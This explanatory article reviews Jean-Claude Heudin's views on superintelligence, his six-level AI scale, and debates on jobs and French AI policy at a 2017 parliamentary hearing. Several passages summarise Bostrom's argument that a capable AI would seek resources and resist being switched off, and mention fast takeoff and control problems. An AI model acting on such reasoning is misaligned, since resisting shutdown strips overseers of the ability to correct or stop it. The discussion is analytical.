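# Jean-Claude Heudin on superintelligence and existential risk from AI

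## Who is Jean-Claude Heudin, and which warnings about AI was he speaking amid?

Jean-Claude Heudin (born 1957) is a French researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and artificial life who also writes and lectures for the general public. He has discussed whether machines could outgrow human intelligence and human control in blog posts, books and talks, and most fully at a French parliamentary hearing in 2017. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Those who fear it speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. By 2014, when newspapers were covering this dispute heavily, Heudin had been publishing research for almost thirty years and had spent more than half of that time trying to make software behave like something alive.

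Heudin started as an engineer. According to his publisher Odile Jacob's page for *Robots and Avatars* (2009), he worked in electronics and telecommunications for ten years. A computer-science bibliography, *Jean-Claude Heudin*, lists at least 21 papers between 1985 and 2018. The early ones deal with rule systems for process control, an operating system for onboard AI and a fast microprocessor. From 1997 he published at conferences on artificial evolution, and later at ones on virtual worlds and software agents. By 2007 he was running the research laboratory of the Institut international du multimédia, part of the Léonard de Vinci university centre at La Défense, outside Paris.

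### Artificial life

Artificial life is the study of life by building systems, mostly in software, that evolve, organise themselves or behave like living things. A simple example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each step, an "on" cell stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on only if exactly three are. Although the rules don't include movement, a five-cell pattern called the glider moves across the grid, re-forming one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

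Heudin (2006) asked on his blog whether the glider could pass for a minimal living creature. It keeps reconstituting itself, as an organism does, but most collisions with other patterns destroy it, and he judged it too simple to be a convincing model.

He was more impressed by programs such as Tierra, Avida and LifeDrop, in which digital organisms carry "digital DNA" that mutates and recombines. In a March 2006 post, Heudin wrote that some of these organisms were getting close to the biological definition of life and already had most of the required features. He left open whether any of them was really alive, and whether their evolution was really open-ended. The organisms live inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, and he remarked that this layer also protects the computer world outside. He made the remark as a practical engineering point, and nothing in the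 post suggests that he feared the organisms.

He had some standing in this small field. The University of York's *Jean-Claude Heudin* page lists an anthology he edited, *Virtual Worlds*, whose contributors include Thomas Ray, the biologist who created Tierra. It also lists two papers from 2003, one of them on how species form in LifeDrop. The contents list of a French textbook, *Sommaire Vie Artificielle*, lists him with Stephen Wolfram and Christopher Langton under the heading of classifications.

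### Artificial creatures and the fear of them

In January 2006 Heudin told his blog readers that he was finishing a reference work on the history of artificial creatures, nearly 800 pages long. The library record for the published book, *Les créatures artificielles*, gives 494 pages and a printing date of 2007. Odile Jacob put it on sale in January 2008. The librarians' summary describes a history of more than two thousand years, from cave paintings and animated statues through the automata of the Enlightenment to computer viruses and video-game heroes. It includes the Golem, Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator, creatures that have both fascinated and frightened people. The summary ends with a question it attributes to Heudin, which is whether we are about to create life and, if so, which kind.

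The publisher goes further on its English page for the same book, titled *Artificial Life* (2008). It asks whether the old warnings against playing God are outmoded, and whether people should lose their fear of artificial life. These questions are sales copy and don't establish Heudin's own view; the answers are in the book. According to the same page, the third part of the book covers the cultural and ethical challenges of artificial life as well as the technical ones, so he evidently thought the subject raised some problems.

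Heudin's blog post *Robots & Avatars* (2009) announced his next book, *Robots et avatars*, an illustrated volume for readers young and old. In the post, he wrote of a "symbiotic future" in which creator and creation mix. A post announcing an illustrated book is slim evidence, but it suggests that he expected company from machines rather than conquest.

The creatures he was building at the time were modest. Alicia, an online character made for the Hauts-de-Seine county near Paris, used nearly 500 rules to answer questions about starting a company. Ms House, an odder character, consisted of about thirty "personalities", each a small program that computed its own reply to whatever the user typed. The character's identity was supposed to emerge from their interaction. Heudin's *A Schizophrenic Approach for Intelligent Conversational Agents* (2011) compares Ms House with the chatbots Eliza and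 Alice.

Behind Ms House stood a theory of intelligence. In April 2011, in posts that included *The Media Equation and Artificial Creatures* (2011), Heudin sorted earlier AI research into four families:

- symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by rules;
- artificial neural networks, which learn, and whose main use he gave as pattern recognition;
- reactive AI, which builds robots and creatures that respond to their surroundings without an internal model of them;
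- distributed AI, in which many software agents cooperate.

He proposed to draw on all four in what he called Complex Artificial Intelligence. On this view, intelligence is a property of the whole system rather than of any single component. It appears when a great many small agents interact with one another and with their environment "at the edge of order and chaos", where behavior is neither rigid nor random. He expected the future to belong to autonomous, intelligent "living" objects that would talk with their users in ordinary language. Most AI progress since about 2012 has instead come from neural networks, one of the four on his list, through deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

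### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

When Heudin was writing about artificial creatures, the British mathematician Irving J. Good had already made a much more dramatic forecast decades earlier, in 1965. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) retrace his argument in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*. If a machine surpassed people in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make. This process is called the intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the one before, and the difficulty grows faster than the machine's ability, progress slows down and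 the explosion doesn't happen.

At a NASA conference in 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the name "singularity" to a hypothetical moment after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast for people to foresee or steer. He borrowed the term from physics, where the familiar laws break down near a black hole's singularity. *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l'éternité) !*, Lacroix's (2014) report for *Philosophie magazine*, lists the routes Vinge had in mind: computers might become more intelligent than people, the network of computers might "wake up", or people might connect themselves to computers or alter their own brains. Vinge expected one of these to succeed before 2030.

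The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the singularity with a 2005 bestseller. He divides the history of the universe into epochs, from physics and chemistry through life and brains to technology. He predicts that the next epoch, the merger of technology with human intelligence, will begin around 2045. In his view, people could then upload their minds to computers and live forever, provided, as Lacroix quotes him, that they made regular backups.

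Heudin knew these predictions and had a low opinion of them. In June 2012 he posted the abstract of a talk he was to give in Paris, which begins by listing the singularity and the intelligent supercomputer among the fantasies that AI has always attracted. He wrote that novels and films had made things worse by showing AI as all-knowing and warlike, while the actual laboratory work was far more laborious and its applications more reassuring. He wanted machines to complement human intelligence and had no interest in making them think as people do.

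His reason for doubt was what he called the complexity barrier. He started from the uncanny valley, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori's observation that when a humanoid robot looks almost human, its remaining flaws strike people as monstrous. Heudin thought the effect went well beyond robots. The closer a model of any complex system comes to the real thing, the more each small detail matters, so the last stretch is by far the hardest. Heudin's *Vallée de l'étrange et barrière de complexité* (2012) attributes the barrier to people's still poor understanding of complex phenomena and to technologies that cannot yet produce systems as complex as a living being. Engineers can simulate such a being cleverly, but Heudin wrote that making one remained out of reach, "no offense to the supporters of the impending technological singularity".

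In April 2011, Heudin wrote that for complex systems, no equivalence between a real phenomenon and its model is possible. A year later, he added "yet" to the argument twice, both times in brackets. This wording allows that the barrier could fall, and in 2012 he was objecting to people who thought the singularity was imminent.

The barrier also would not necessarily block what Good and Vinge predicted. Heudin was asking whether anyone could build a creature that people could not tell from a living one, but an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far less complex than a living being. So even if the barrier is real, it is a much better argument against artificial people than against superintelligence.

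Heudin also thought the barrier could easily be crossed by starting from living beings and modifying them with biotechnology and nanotechnology, rather than building up from machines. This is close to Vinge's idea of altered human brains, although Heudin was writing about cyborgs and did not mention superhuman minds. In 2012 he expressed caution about this approach, not about AI. He hoped that ethical guardrails would let people make the jump "without falling into the abyss of the valley of monsters".

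### The warnings of 2014

Two years later, in 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a different argument in *Superintelligence*, and later sceptics have had to answer it more than Good's or Kurzweil's. Bostrom starts by claiming that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system may have almost any goal. He then argues that most goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. A machine whose only aim is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate more if it acquires more computers, but will stop calculating if someone switches it off. It therefore has reason to gain resources and resist being stopped, even without malice or a built-in survival instinct. People may fail to restrain such a machine if it is far more capable than they are.

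Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, explained why it is hard to give the machine a better goal. Programmers would have to specify nearly all human values, almost perfectly, or a machine told to eradicate disease might do it by killing everyone. His explanation appeared in a Spanish version of an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by ensegundos.do.

Most people first met these ideas through more famous names. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking signed an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, as the University of Cambridge (2014) announced. The article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, was prompted by a new Hollywood film about a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a supercomputer. In it, they warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might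 also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that AI was probably the greatest threat to human existence and called for some national or international supervision, according to Gènéthique. At the start of December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned, as Good had, that once humans had developed it, it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate.

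AFP asked scientists about this, and Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, found them divided. Bostrom said that the threat was not immediate but that machines would eventually surpass biological intelligence, with significant existential risks. Of the two French AI specialists they quoted, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called Hawking's warning "over the top" and said no data supported it, and Mathieu Lafourcade found it a little apocalyptic. Allan Tucker, a British computer scientist, argued that the drive to survive is key to AI and very difficult to build into a machine. Bostrom's argument was designed to answer this objection, since he held that a machine would protect itself as a means to whatever other goals it had.

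Heudin does not appear in the English or Spanish version of the report, and his views cannot be inferred from those of his French colleagues. No reply in which he names Hawking or Musk has been found, and it is unknown whether he ever answered Bostrom.

He did write about the same film. His book *Immortalité numérique* (2014) is subtitled *Intelligence artificielle et transcendance*, and the literary scholar Marc Arino quotes it at length in footnotes to *Viralités, parasitages et piratages dans Transcendance (2014) de Wally Pfister*. In these passages Heudin mostly explains terms. He reserves "strong AI" for a machine that is self-aware and truly understands its own reasoning, which is a stricter definition than the one used at the 2017 hearing, where the phrase meant general, human-like abilities. He places the singularity at the level of an intelligence that would surpass any human, or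 perhaps all humans together, and adds only that no such intelligence is yet known.

He is much less neutral about uploading. Scanning and simulating a whole brain would teach scientists a good deal, he writes, but it is extremely unlikely that anyone could mistake the copy's behaviour for the original's. He asks the reader to imagine waking up blind, deaf and mute, with no feeling in any limb, like a brain in a jar. He also regrets that the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science has become a synonym for transhumanism, which he describes as a philosophy of radically transforming humanity. He points out that researchers can combine those fields without wanting to create a post-human. In the quoted passages, he doesn't forecast when superintelligence might arrive or answer the argument about goals.

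The surviving record is patchy. For the years before 2013 there are only his blog, a list of papers and a few abstracts, and for the two Odile Jacob books mainly the publisher's descriptions and a library summary. *Immortalité numérique* is available here only through Arino's quotations. The fullest statement is his evidence to the parliamentary hearing of 19 January 2017, where he ranked AI on a scale of six levels. Next is a talk he gave to the bank Société Générale in April 2019. The bank's *In search of Proustian AI* reports him as saying that a machine can express emotions and recognise them in others, but that he thinks it feels none. He called AI "a fantastic tool, but the human role remains central".

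## Does Heudin think superintelligence is possible?

In 2017 Heudin ruled out an "ultimate" artificial intelligence, but he said only that machines that would outdo people at most tasks were a long way off. He was speaking on 19 January at a public hearing before OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. The transcript is in the Assemblée nationale's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*.

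Heudin mostly wanted to calm the discussion. As in 2012, he blamed films for the public's alarm, this time American blockbusters, and contrasted them with the slow work done in laboratories.

### Six levels instead of two

Other speakers had divided AI into weak (limited to particular tasks) and strong (with general abilities like a human's). Heudin found that distinction rather flimsy and proposed six levels instead.

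| Level | What the AI can do | Where Heudin placed it in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worse than humans at specific tasks | The great majority of current systems, including most deep learning and speech recognition |
| 2 | Equal to humans at specific tasks | No example given |
| 3 | Better than most humans at specific tasks | The stage reached with AlphaGo |
| 4 | Better than every human at specific tasks | The start of "utopia" |
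| 5 | Better than humans at a majority of tasks | Not any time soon, "far from it" |
| 6 | "Ultimate" AI, a dystopia or a utopia | "For me, it's never!" |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Heudin probably used "utopia" to mean a pipe dream, as French speakers often do, rather than a happy society.

The scale has no level for a machine roughly as good as people overall. It goes from beating everyone at one task to beating people at most tasks. Heudin also didn't define "ultimate". Superintelligence covers almost every field, which is more than level five requires. If he meant level six to include superintelligence, he thought superintelligence impossible. If he meant only some perfect or godlike intellect, he could say "never" to that and still expect machines far more intelligent than us. He probably did mean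 to include superintelligence, since nothing else on his scale goes beyond "a majority of tasks", but the transcript doesn't confirm this.

### The jump he dated to 2013

Heudin was impressed by deep learning. He described a "scorching summer" for AI since 2013 and attributed it to a combination of three things. Canadian researchers had managed, "a bit by chance", to initialise networks with many layers. The big American internet companies had huge amounts of data. Graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, supplied the computing power. He said that before 2013 a neural network recognised a picture of a cat only about 50% of the time, and that success rates were now close to 100%. Engineers had once needed to build a model of each complex problem, but with enough data they could now let the machine learn one.

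Initialising a network means choosing starting values for its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training then adjusts the weights bit by bit to reduce the network's errors, using an error signal that has to travel back through every layer. If each layer halves the signal, only about a millionth is left after twenty layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. If each layer doubles it, the signal explodes. So a deep network with badly chosen starting weights may not learn at all.

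Jean Ponce, a computer-vision researcher, told the hearing that he had liked Heudin's talk but that this detail was wrong. He said nobody had discovered a way of initialising networks in 2013; people had simply used more data and a lot of computing power. Heudin answered "We can discuss it!" and the debate moved on.

Ponce is mostly right about the history. Canadian researchers did make initialisation work, but earlier. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed that a deep network trains well if each layer first learns, on its own, to model the output of the layer below. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal worked out how large random starting weights should be. The result that convinced the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, in Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The correct label was missing from their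 network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards for five or six days, and started most of it from small random weights without first training it layer by layer.

Ponce's "simply" is still an exaggeration. The Toronto team also used units that pass positive signals through unchanged, which sped up learning, and switched off random units during training so that the network couldn't rely too much on a few of them. And "by chance" is an odd description of Hinton's work, since he had studied neural networks for decades.

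Heudin's cat figures are imprecise too. On a test with only cats and dogs, guessing would score 50%. Philippe Golle reached 82.7% on such a test in 2008 without deep learning, and the winner of a public contest on similar pictures reached 98.9% in early 2014. A harder test with many categories could well have given a figure close to Heudin's starting one, but he didn't name a test.

This dispute matters for forecasting. If more data and computing power are enough to explain the jump, progress depends on things companies can buy, and forecasters can project it from past spending and results. If the jump took a lucky discovery, nobody can predict when the next one will come. Heudin's version of the history therefore suits his view of the future, but it had weaker support than the alternative.

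### Punctuated equilibria

That view came out a little later in the debate, while Ponce and the essayist Laurent Alexandre were arguing about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Heudin remarked that Gordon Moore would be the first to say that his law doesn't apply to AI. He added that he was very wary of any talk of exponentials, and that scientific and technological discovery looked to him more like "punctuated equilibria", with long phases of groping about and then sudden advances. (The transcript has "Jean-Christophe Heudin" here, apparently a mix-up with Jean-Christophe Baillie, who spoke at the same session. The same slip occurs where Heudin answers a question about his own evidence, so the remark is almost certainly his.)

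The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of punctuated equilibria in 1972. They held that most species change little for very long periods and that most change happens in short bursts, when new species split off.

Applied to technology, the idea is a reasonable objection to forecasts like Kurzweil's, which project a curve forward to a date. Suppose a forecaster thinks machines need to improve a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. If they double every year, that takes ten years, and if they double every two years, it takes twenty. But if they barely improve for years and then improve suddenly, the forecaster has no steady doubling time from which to calculate a date. Kurzweil answers that each technology does slow down, but the next one takes over and the overall curve stays exponential. Evidence is needed to decide whether that holds for AI, and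 Heudin cited none.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software tasks that the best models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is the kind of steady exponential that Heudin had distrusted, and it continued through several changes in how companies build models. The data cover only a few years and mostly one kind of work, so he could still be right about the longer run.

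Sudden advances should not reassure people worried about superintelligence. They worry most about a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours. In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, Leroux and Larivée describe the singularity itself as a "sudden leap" in AI's capabilities. If progress comes in bursts, as Heudin thinks, a quiet decade would not be evidence that the next one will be quiet, and people might get less warning than they would from steady progress. His argument is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the date, but it gives no reason to think the bursts will stop at human level.

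### What "never" rests on

Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people would resist control if it had the wrong goal. His argument depends on such a machine existing, which Heudin rejects, assuming he would put it at level six. At the hearing, Heudin did not discuss the rest of the argument, including what goals an AI might have, whether it would resist being switched off, or whether it could improve itself.

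He also gave no reason for saying "never". His remarks about laborious research and uneven progress are only reasons to expect a long wait. He didn't mention his 2012 complexity barrier, which in any case concerned imitating living beings. Ponce pointed out in the debate that nobody had a theory of why neural networks work as well as they do. Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could establish a limit on what the networks will eventually do.

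A level-five machine, which is better than people at most tasks, might also be better at AI research, breaking into computers and persuading people. It could be very hard to control even if it were not "ultimate" in any sense. Heudin called level five distant but never called it impossible, so his scale still leaves a control problem for the future.

Two years later he gave up one common reason for believing in a ceiling, that machines will never be creative enough to have new ideas. In his April 2019 talk, as Societe Generale reported it, he treated the question of machine creativity as settled. "Creativity is not a magical, innate phenomenon," he said. He said that people have methods that help them to be more creative, and that a programmer can turn those methods into algorithms.

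Heudin also said that a machine cannot feel pain and that pain is fundamental to much of what people do, though he allowed that whether machines feel is a philosophical question. This doesn't support "never" either. Chess programs beat the best human players without feeling anything, and Bostrom's argument concerns what a machine does, whatever it feels. Heudin may have thought that a lack of pain would also limit what machines can achieve, but the report of the talk doesn't include that argument.

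Alongside the talk, the bank printed a Proust questionnaire that Heudin answered in the role of a machine. The answers include "transcendence, hence access to consciousness" as a dream and "becoming conscious" as the worst fear, but these are not his opinions.

### The scale against events

Level four was already out of date when Heudin described it. A pocket calculator is better than every human at arithmetic. Chess programs on ordinary computers were beating the best players within about ten years of Deep Blue's victory. Konieczny's lecture slides, *Intelligence artificielle* (2019), list four systems under the heading "AI stronger than humans": Deep Blue, the quiz-show winner Watson (2011), AlphaGo (2016) and the poker program Libratus (2017). Libratus was in the middle of its match against four leading professionals on the day of the hearing, and won it eleven days later.

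His placing of AlphaGo is easier to defend, because Lee Sedol had won a game against it. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also rated it just short of superhuman, as better than at least 99% of skilled adults. But around New Year 2017, about two weeks before Heudin spoke, a newer version had played sixty fast online games against top professionals and lost none. In May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to nil. AI had therefore reached the start of "utopia" in Go little more than four months after the hearing, and may have reached it before Heudin spoke.

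Heudin's example of a task where machines were still below human level, speech recognition, was more debatable. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers had reported a system that made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. Everyday speech in noisy rooms was harder, so Heudin may have been right about the products people used.

For level five, the answer depends on which tasks count, and Heudin didn't say. AI research is the most relevant, because an intelligence explosion would start there. Much of it is programming, which METR's software tasks test. In March 2025, the best model had about an even chance of finishing a task that took a person an hour. If that task length doubled every seven months, it would reach a full working day by the end of 2026. Succeeding on half of attempts is a lower standard than outperforming a person,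 and the measure leaves out physical work, so it can't show that AI has reached level five. But a listener who heard "far from it" in 2017 would probably have expected slower progress.

Alexandre made a more mistaken forecast than Heudin at the same hearing, saying that he didn't expect strong AI for several centuries. He also recalled an expert who had predicted in 1997 that computers would take one or two hundred years to master Go. Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who chaired the government's advisory council on employment, replied that people had made mistakes in the other direction too. Alexandre has since changed his mind. In a more recent interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he expects AI to overtake nearly all humans in 2027, citing its progress in mathematics.

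Heudin has made no known statement on superintelligence since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it is unclear whether he would still say "never". His latest known statement on AI is from around the turn of 2025–26. *Generative Music from the Quantum World* announced a talk for workshops in March 2026 at IRCAM, the Paris institute for music and acoustics research. It concerns Angelia, a music program he has been developing since 2017. Angelia analyses the music it produces and uses the result to update what he calls an "emotional metabolism", which changes how expressively it plays. This is close to the machine he described in 2019, one that expresses emotion, and he does not claim in the abstract that Angelia feels any. According to the abstract on IRCAM's site, he designed it for an artist to play, "not to replace him", and it runs on an ordinary tablet without a data centre.

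## Which problems does Heudin consider more urgent?

Heudin summed up his evidence to the 2017 hearing by saying that education and training should come first. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, he thought that American films had alarmed the public and that higher education was doing very little to correct the impression they gave. He spent only a few sentences on machines that might surpass people, and more on teaching, jobs and French companies.

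### Education and public fear

Heudin said he gave almost one lecture a week to "evangelise", reassure the public and demystify AI. He was also a regular guest on *La Tête au carré*, a science programme on France Inter radio, and he credited some media outlets with doing their job.

He was harder on higher education. Few institutions offered students even an introduction to what was at stake, he said, and teachers made almost no use of AI in their own courses. He worried particularly about business schools, because data and predictive analysis would change their students' future jobs. Axelle Lemaire, the junior minister for digital affairs, told the hearing later that day that an informal count had found about a hundred French AI courses, including excellent master's degrees. Both can be right, since a country may train good specialists while its marketing students learn nothing about AI.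 Heudin ran a school of internet and multimedia studies, so he had a professional interest in the teaching he recommended, but the gap he described was plausible.

His explanation of the fear is weaker. Lemaire said that 65% of French people were worried about the development of AI, compared with 36% of the British and 22% of Americans. If Hollywood were the main cause, Americans should have been at least as frightened as the French. By 2025 half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, tying with Italians for the highest share among 25 countries. The films had been around for decades by then, so something else probably changed Americans' minds.

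Correcting the films is still useful, because someone who expects a hateful robot may overlook a machine that does harm while pursuing the goal its makers gave it, which is the case Bostrom worries about. But Heudin also wanted to reassure people, and a fear that comes from fiction can still be about a real danger. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, though he got the physics wrong and had them explode for years. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. Readers who feared atomic bombs because of Wells would have been right to fear them, even though they misunderstood how the bombs worked.

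### Does AI destroy jobs?

Heudin thought this was very uncertain. He conceded that researchers could so far establish only correlations and that their studies sometimes contradicted each other, but he said that the countries with the most robots had the lowest unemployment. He was sure only that AI was deeply changing a growing number of occupations, and he thought that simply comparing jobs destroyed with jobs created was too crude.

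Carrère-Gée had presented a study earlier in the session that broadly supported him. Her council used up to twenty questions from a national survey of working conditions to estimate how vulnerable each job was to automation. Fewer than 10% of jobs passed 0.7, the threshold at which the council considered a job threatened, although about half would change substantially. She acknowledged that a threshold of 0.65 might have given somewhat different results, and that the study considered only existing technology and ignored whether automation would be profitable.

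The council's list of the most vulnerable workers included cleaners and gardeners. Jean-Christophe Baillie, a robotics entrepreneur, said that the cleaners he passed in the morning did staggeringly complex work that robots could not handle. Alexandre objected that the council was thinking about robots when it should have been thinking about software. He said that robots are expensive and mostly replace less skilled workers, whereas AI without a body costs little and can replace highly qualified ones.

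Alexandre's distinction also weakens Heudin's main evidence, which concerned robots. Even for robots, the pattern holds only partly. The International Federation of Robotics counts industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, and its 2016 figures can be compared with national unemployment rates, rounded here to whole numbers.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2016 | Unemployment, 2016 |
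|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 631 | 4% |
| Singapore | 488 | 2% |
| Germany | 309 | 4% |
| Japan | 303 | 3% |
| Italy | 185 | 12% |
| Spain | 160 | 20% |
| France | 132 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 5% |

Heudin was right about the four countries at the top, but the relationship disappears further down. Spain had more than twice Britain's robot density and about four times its unemployment.

The top four don't show that robots protect jobs either. A company that can't find workers has a strong reason to buy robots, so low unemployment may cause automation rather than the other way round. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that countries whose workforces age faster adopt more robots, which fits this explanation. Successful exporters of cars and electronics also need both robots and workers. To find out how robots affect jobs, researchers have to compare otherwise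 similar places or firms that automate at different rates.

Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for local labour markets in the United States. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it already had and how fast robots were spreading in those industries. One extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no overall job loss, because new service jobs made up for lost manufacturing ones, though young people had fewer openings in manufacturing. With Claire Lelarge, Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. Those firms took on more workers, but their competitors cut jobs, and overall, robot adoption was associated with lower employment.

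Heudin was right that the studies conflict. But he was wrong to go on to say "in any case" and offer the correlation as reassurance, because he had just admitted how little correlations could establish.

Most evidence about AI itself dates from after ChatGPT's release, and it is also mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found essentially no effect on pay or hours up to 2024. In January 2025 the CESE, the French state's advisory council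 on economic, social and environmental questions, still treated the matter as unsettled. Its study *Analyse de controverses*, presented by Truffat (2025), set out the arguments for and against AI at work.

The fall in employment among young American workers doesn't refute what Heudin said in 2017, but it makes his distinction between changing jobs and destroying them seem less reassuring. An occupation can change so that it needs fewer beginners, leaving graduates unable to find work even though nobody loses a job. Radiology supports him better. Alexandre told the hearing that AI would outperform the best radiologists before 2030, yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in the specialty.

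### Taxes and French competitiveness

Heudin said that a new tax was no solution, since France would not become more competitive by chaining a ball to the feet of its companies and start-ups. He didn't say which tax he meant, but it was probably the tax on robots that Benoît Hamon was proposing in the Socialist presidential primary, whose first round was three days away.

A tax in France alone would raise French firms' costs relative to their rivals', and the study of French manufacturers suggests that firms that automate take business from those that don't. That is a good reason to be careful with such a tax, but it doesn't settle who should support displaced workers if AI moves income from wages to the owners of machines. Alexandre described such a shift at the hearing, and he rejected Hamon's other proposal, a universal basic income, as suicidal.

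Heudin and Alexandre disagreed most sharply about France. Alexandre called the country part of the third world in AI and warned that it could become the "Zimbabwe of 2080". He said that 65 million French people imported AI through their phones 180 times a day, while France exported its researchers. Heudin hoped the battle wasn't already lost. Alexandre replied that he hadn't said it was, but that the situation was precarious and urgent. Heudin called himself an incorrigible optimist and described AI as a French asset. He admitted that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had left for Facebook, but said that French research was first-rate and the country had dynamic companies.

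Heudin was judging by research and talent, while Alexandre was judging by who owned the products and the data. They agreed that data was important. Alexandre argued that a bad algorithm with plenty of data beats a good one with little, and Heudin then used the same point to explain the advantage of the American internet companies. Ponce told Alexandre in the debate that this was simply untrue, and he also rejected the comparison with the third world.

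Later events partly support each of them. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025 and valued OpenAI at $500 billion a month later. France did have the talent, but American companies still took most of the market.

The two men were much closer on superintelligence, and neither treated loss of control over machines as a present problem. Alexandre, who thought strong AI was centuries away, told the hearing that the real issues were managing and regulating weak AI. Like Heudin, he wanted better schools and training so that people could work alongside machines.

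### A life without work

Baillie was more willing than either of them to imagine strong AI. He thought it was possible but would not predict when, because it would need a real theory of intelligence and nobody can predict when a new idea will come. If strong AI did arrive, he thought machines could also do manual work, which he saw as a chance to reorganise society.

Heudin distinguished work, which people do to meet their needs and would give up if they won the lottery, from activity, which they would carry on doing anyway. He argued that society can't currently afford a generous universal income, and asked who would do the cleaning if everyone received €2,000. Once robots did the cleaning, that objection would disappear. People could choose sport, art or the care of the elderly, or spend their lives reading on the beach, without anyone looking down on them.

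Dominique Gillot, the senator chairing the session, asked what would become of dignity and social usefulness. Baillie said that people could feel useful doing something they had freely chosen. The computer scientist Gilles Dowek added that the wish to be socially useful was a nineteenth-century invention, and gave the example of Casanova, who he said had been of no use to anyone and not at all unhappy.

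Heudin spoke next and rejected the idea of abolishing work in favour of a society of leisure, calling it an "old demon" going back to the Greeks. He said that work gives people a great deal of structure. He offered no evidence for this, though some exists. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and lost track of their days.

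However, Marienthal is a poor test of Baillie's proposal. Its people had lost their income as well as their work, in a society that expected them to have a job. Baillie doubted that things would go well if a large part of the population lost their jobs overnight, and he wanted education to prepare people for freedom over a very long period. Swedish lottery winners are closer to his thought experiment. David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners cut their earnings only modestly, though most prizes were too small to live on. This suggests that many jobs contain some of what Baillie called activity, which is a point in Heudin's favour, but it doesn't show that people need employers to give their lives structure.

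The disagreement was also less immediate than it sounded, because the society Baillie described depends on machines that Heudin thought were very distant. Both men wanted more education until those machines arrive.

### The third hemisphere

Heudin wanted AI to extend human intelligence rather than replace it, and described it as a "third hemisphere" of the brain. Paraphrasing the philosopher Michel Serres, he said that society was becoming extremely complex and would need every kind of intelligence to meet its challenges. He thought some problems were already beyond biological brains and that AI was indispensable for solving them. Societe Generale reports that in his 2019 talk he singled out the interaction between people and machines as an important question for AI research.

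Heudin's image of an enlarged brain describes a good tool well. In the debate, Henri Verdier, then head of the French state's digital services, supported it by claiming that a human and a machine together beat any machine and any human. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) tested that idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. They tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person and to do worse when it was the AI, often because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. If AI keeps improving, people may add less and less to Heudin's enlarged brain, and employers will have less reason to pay them.

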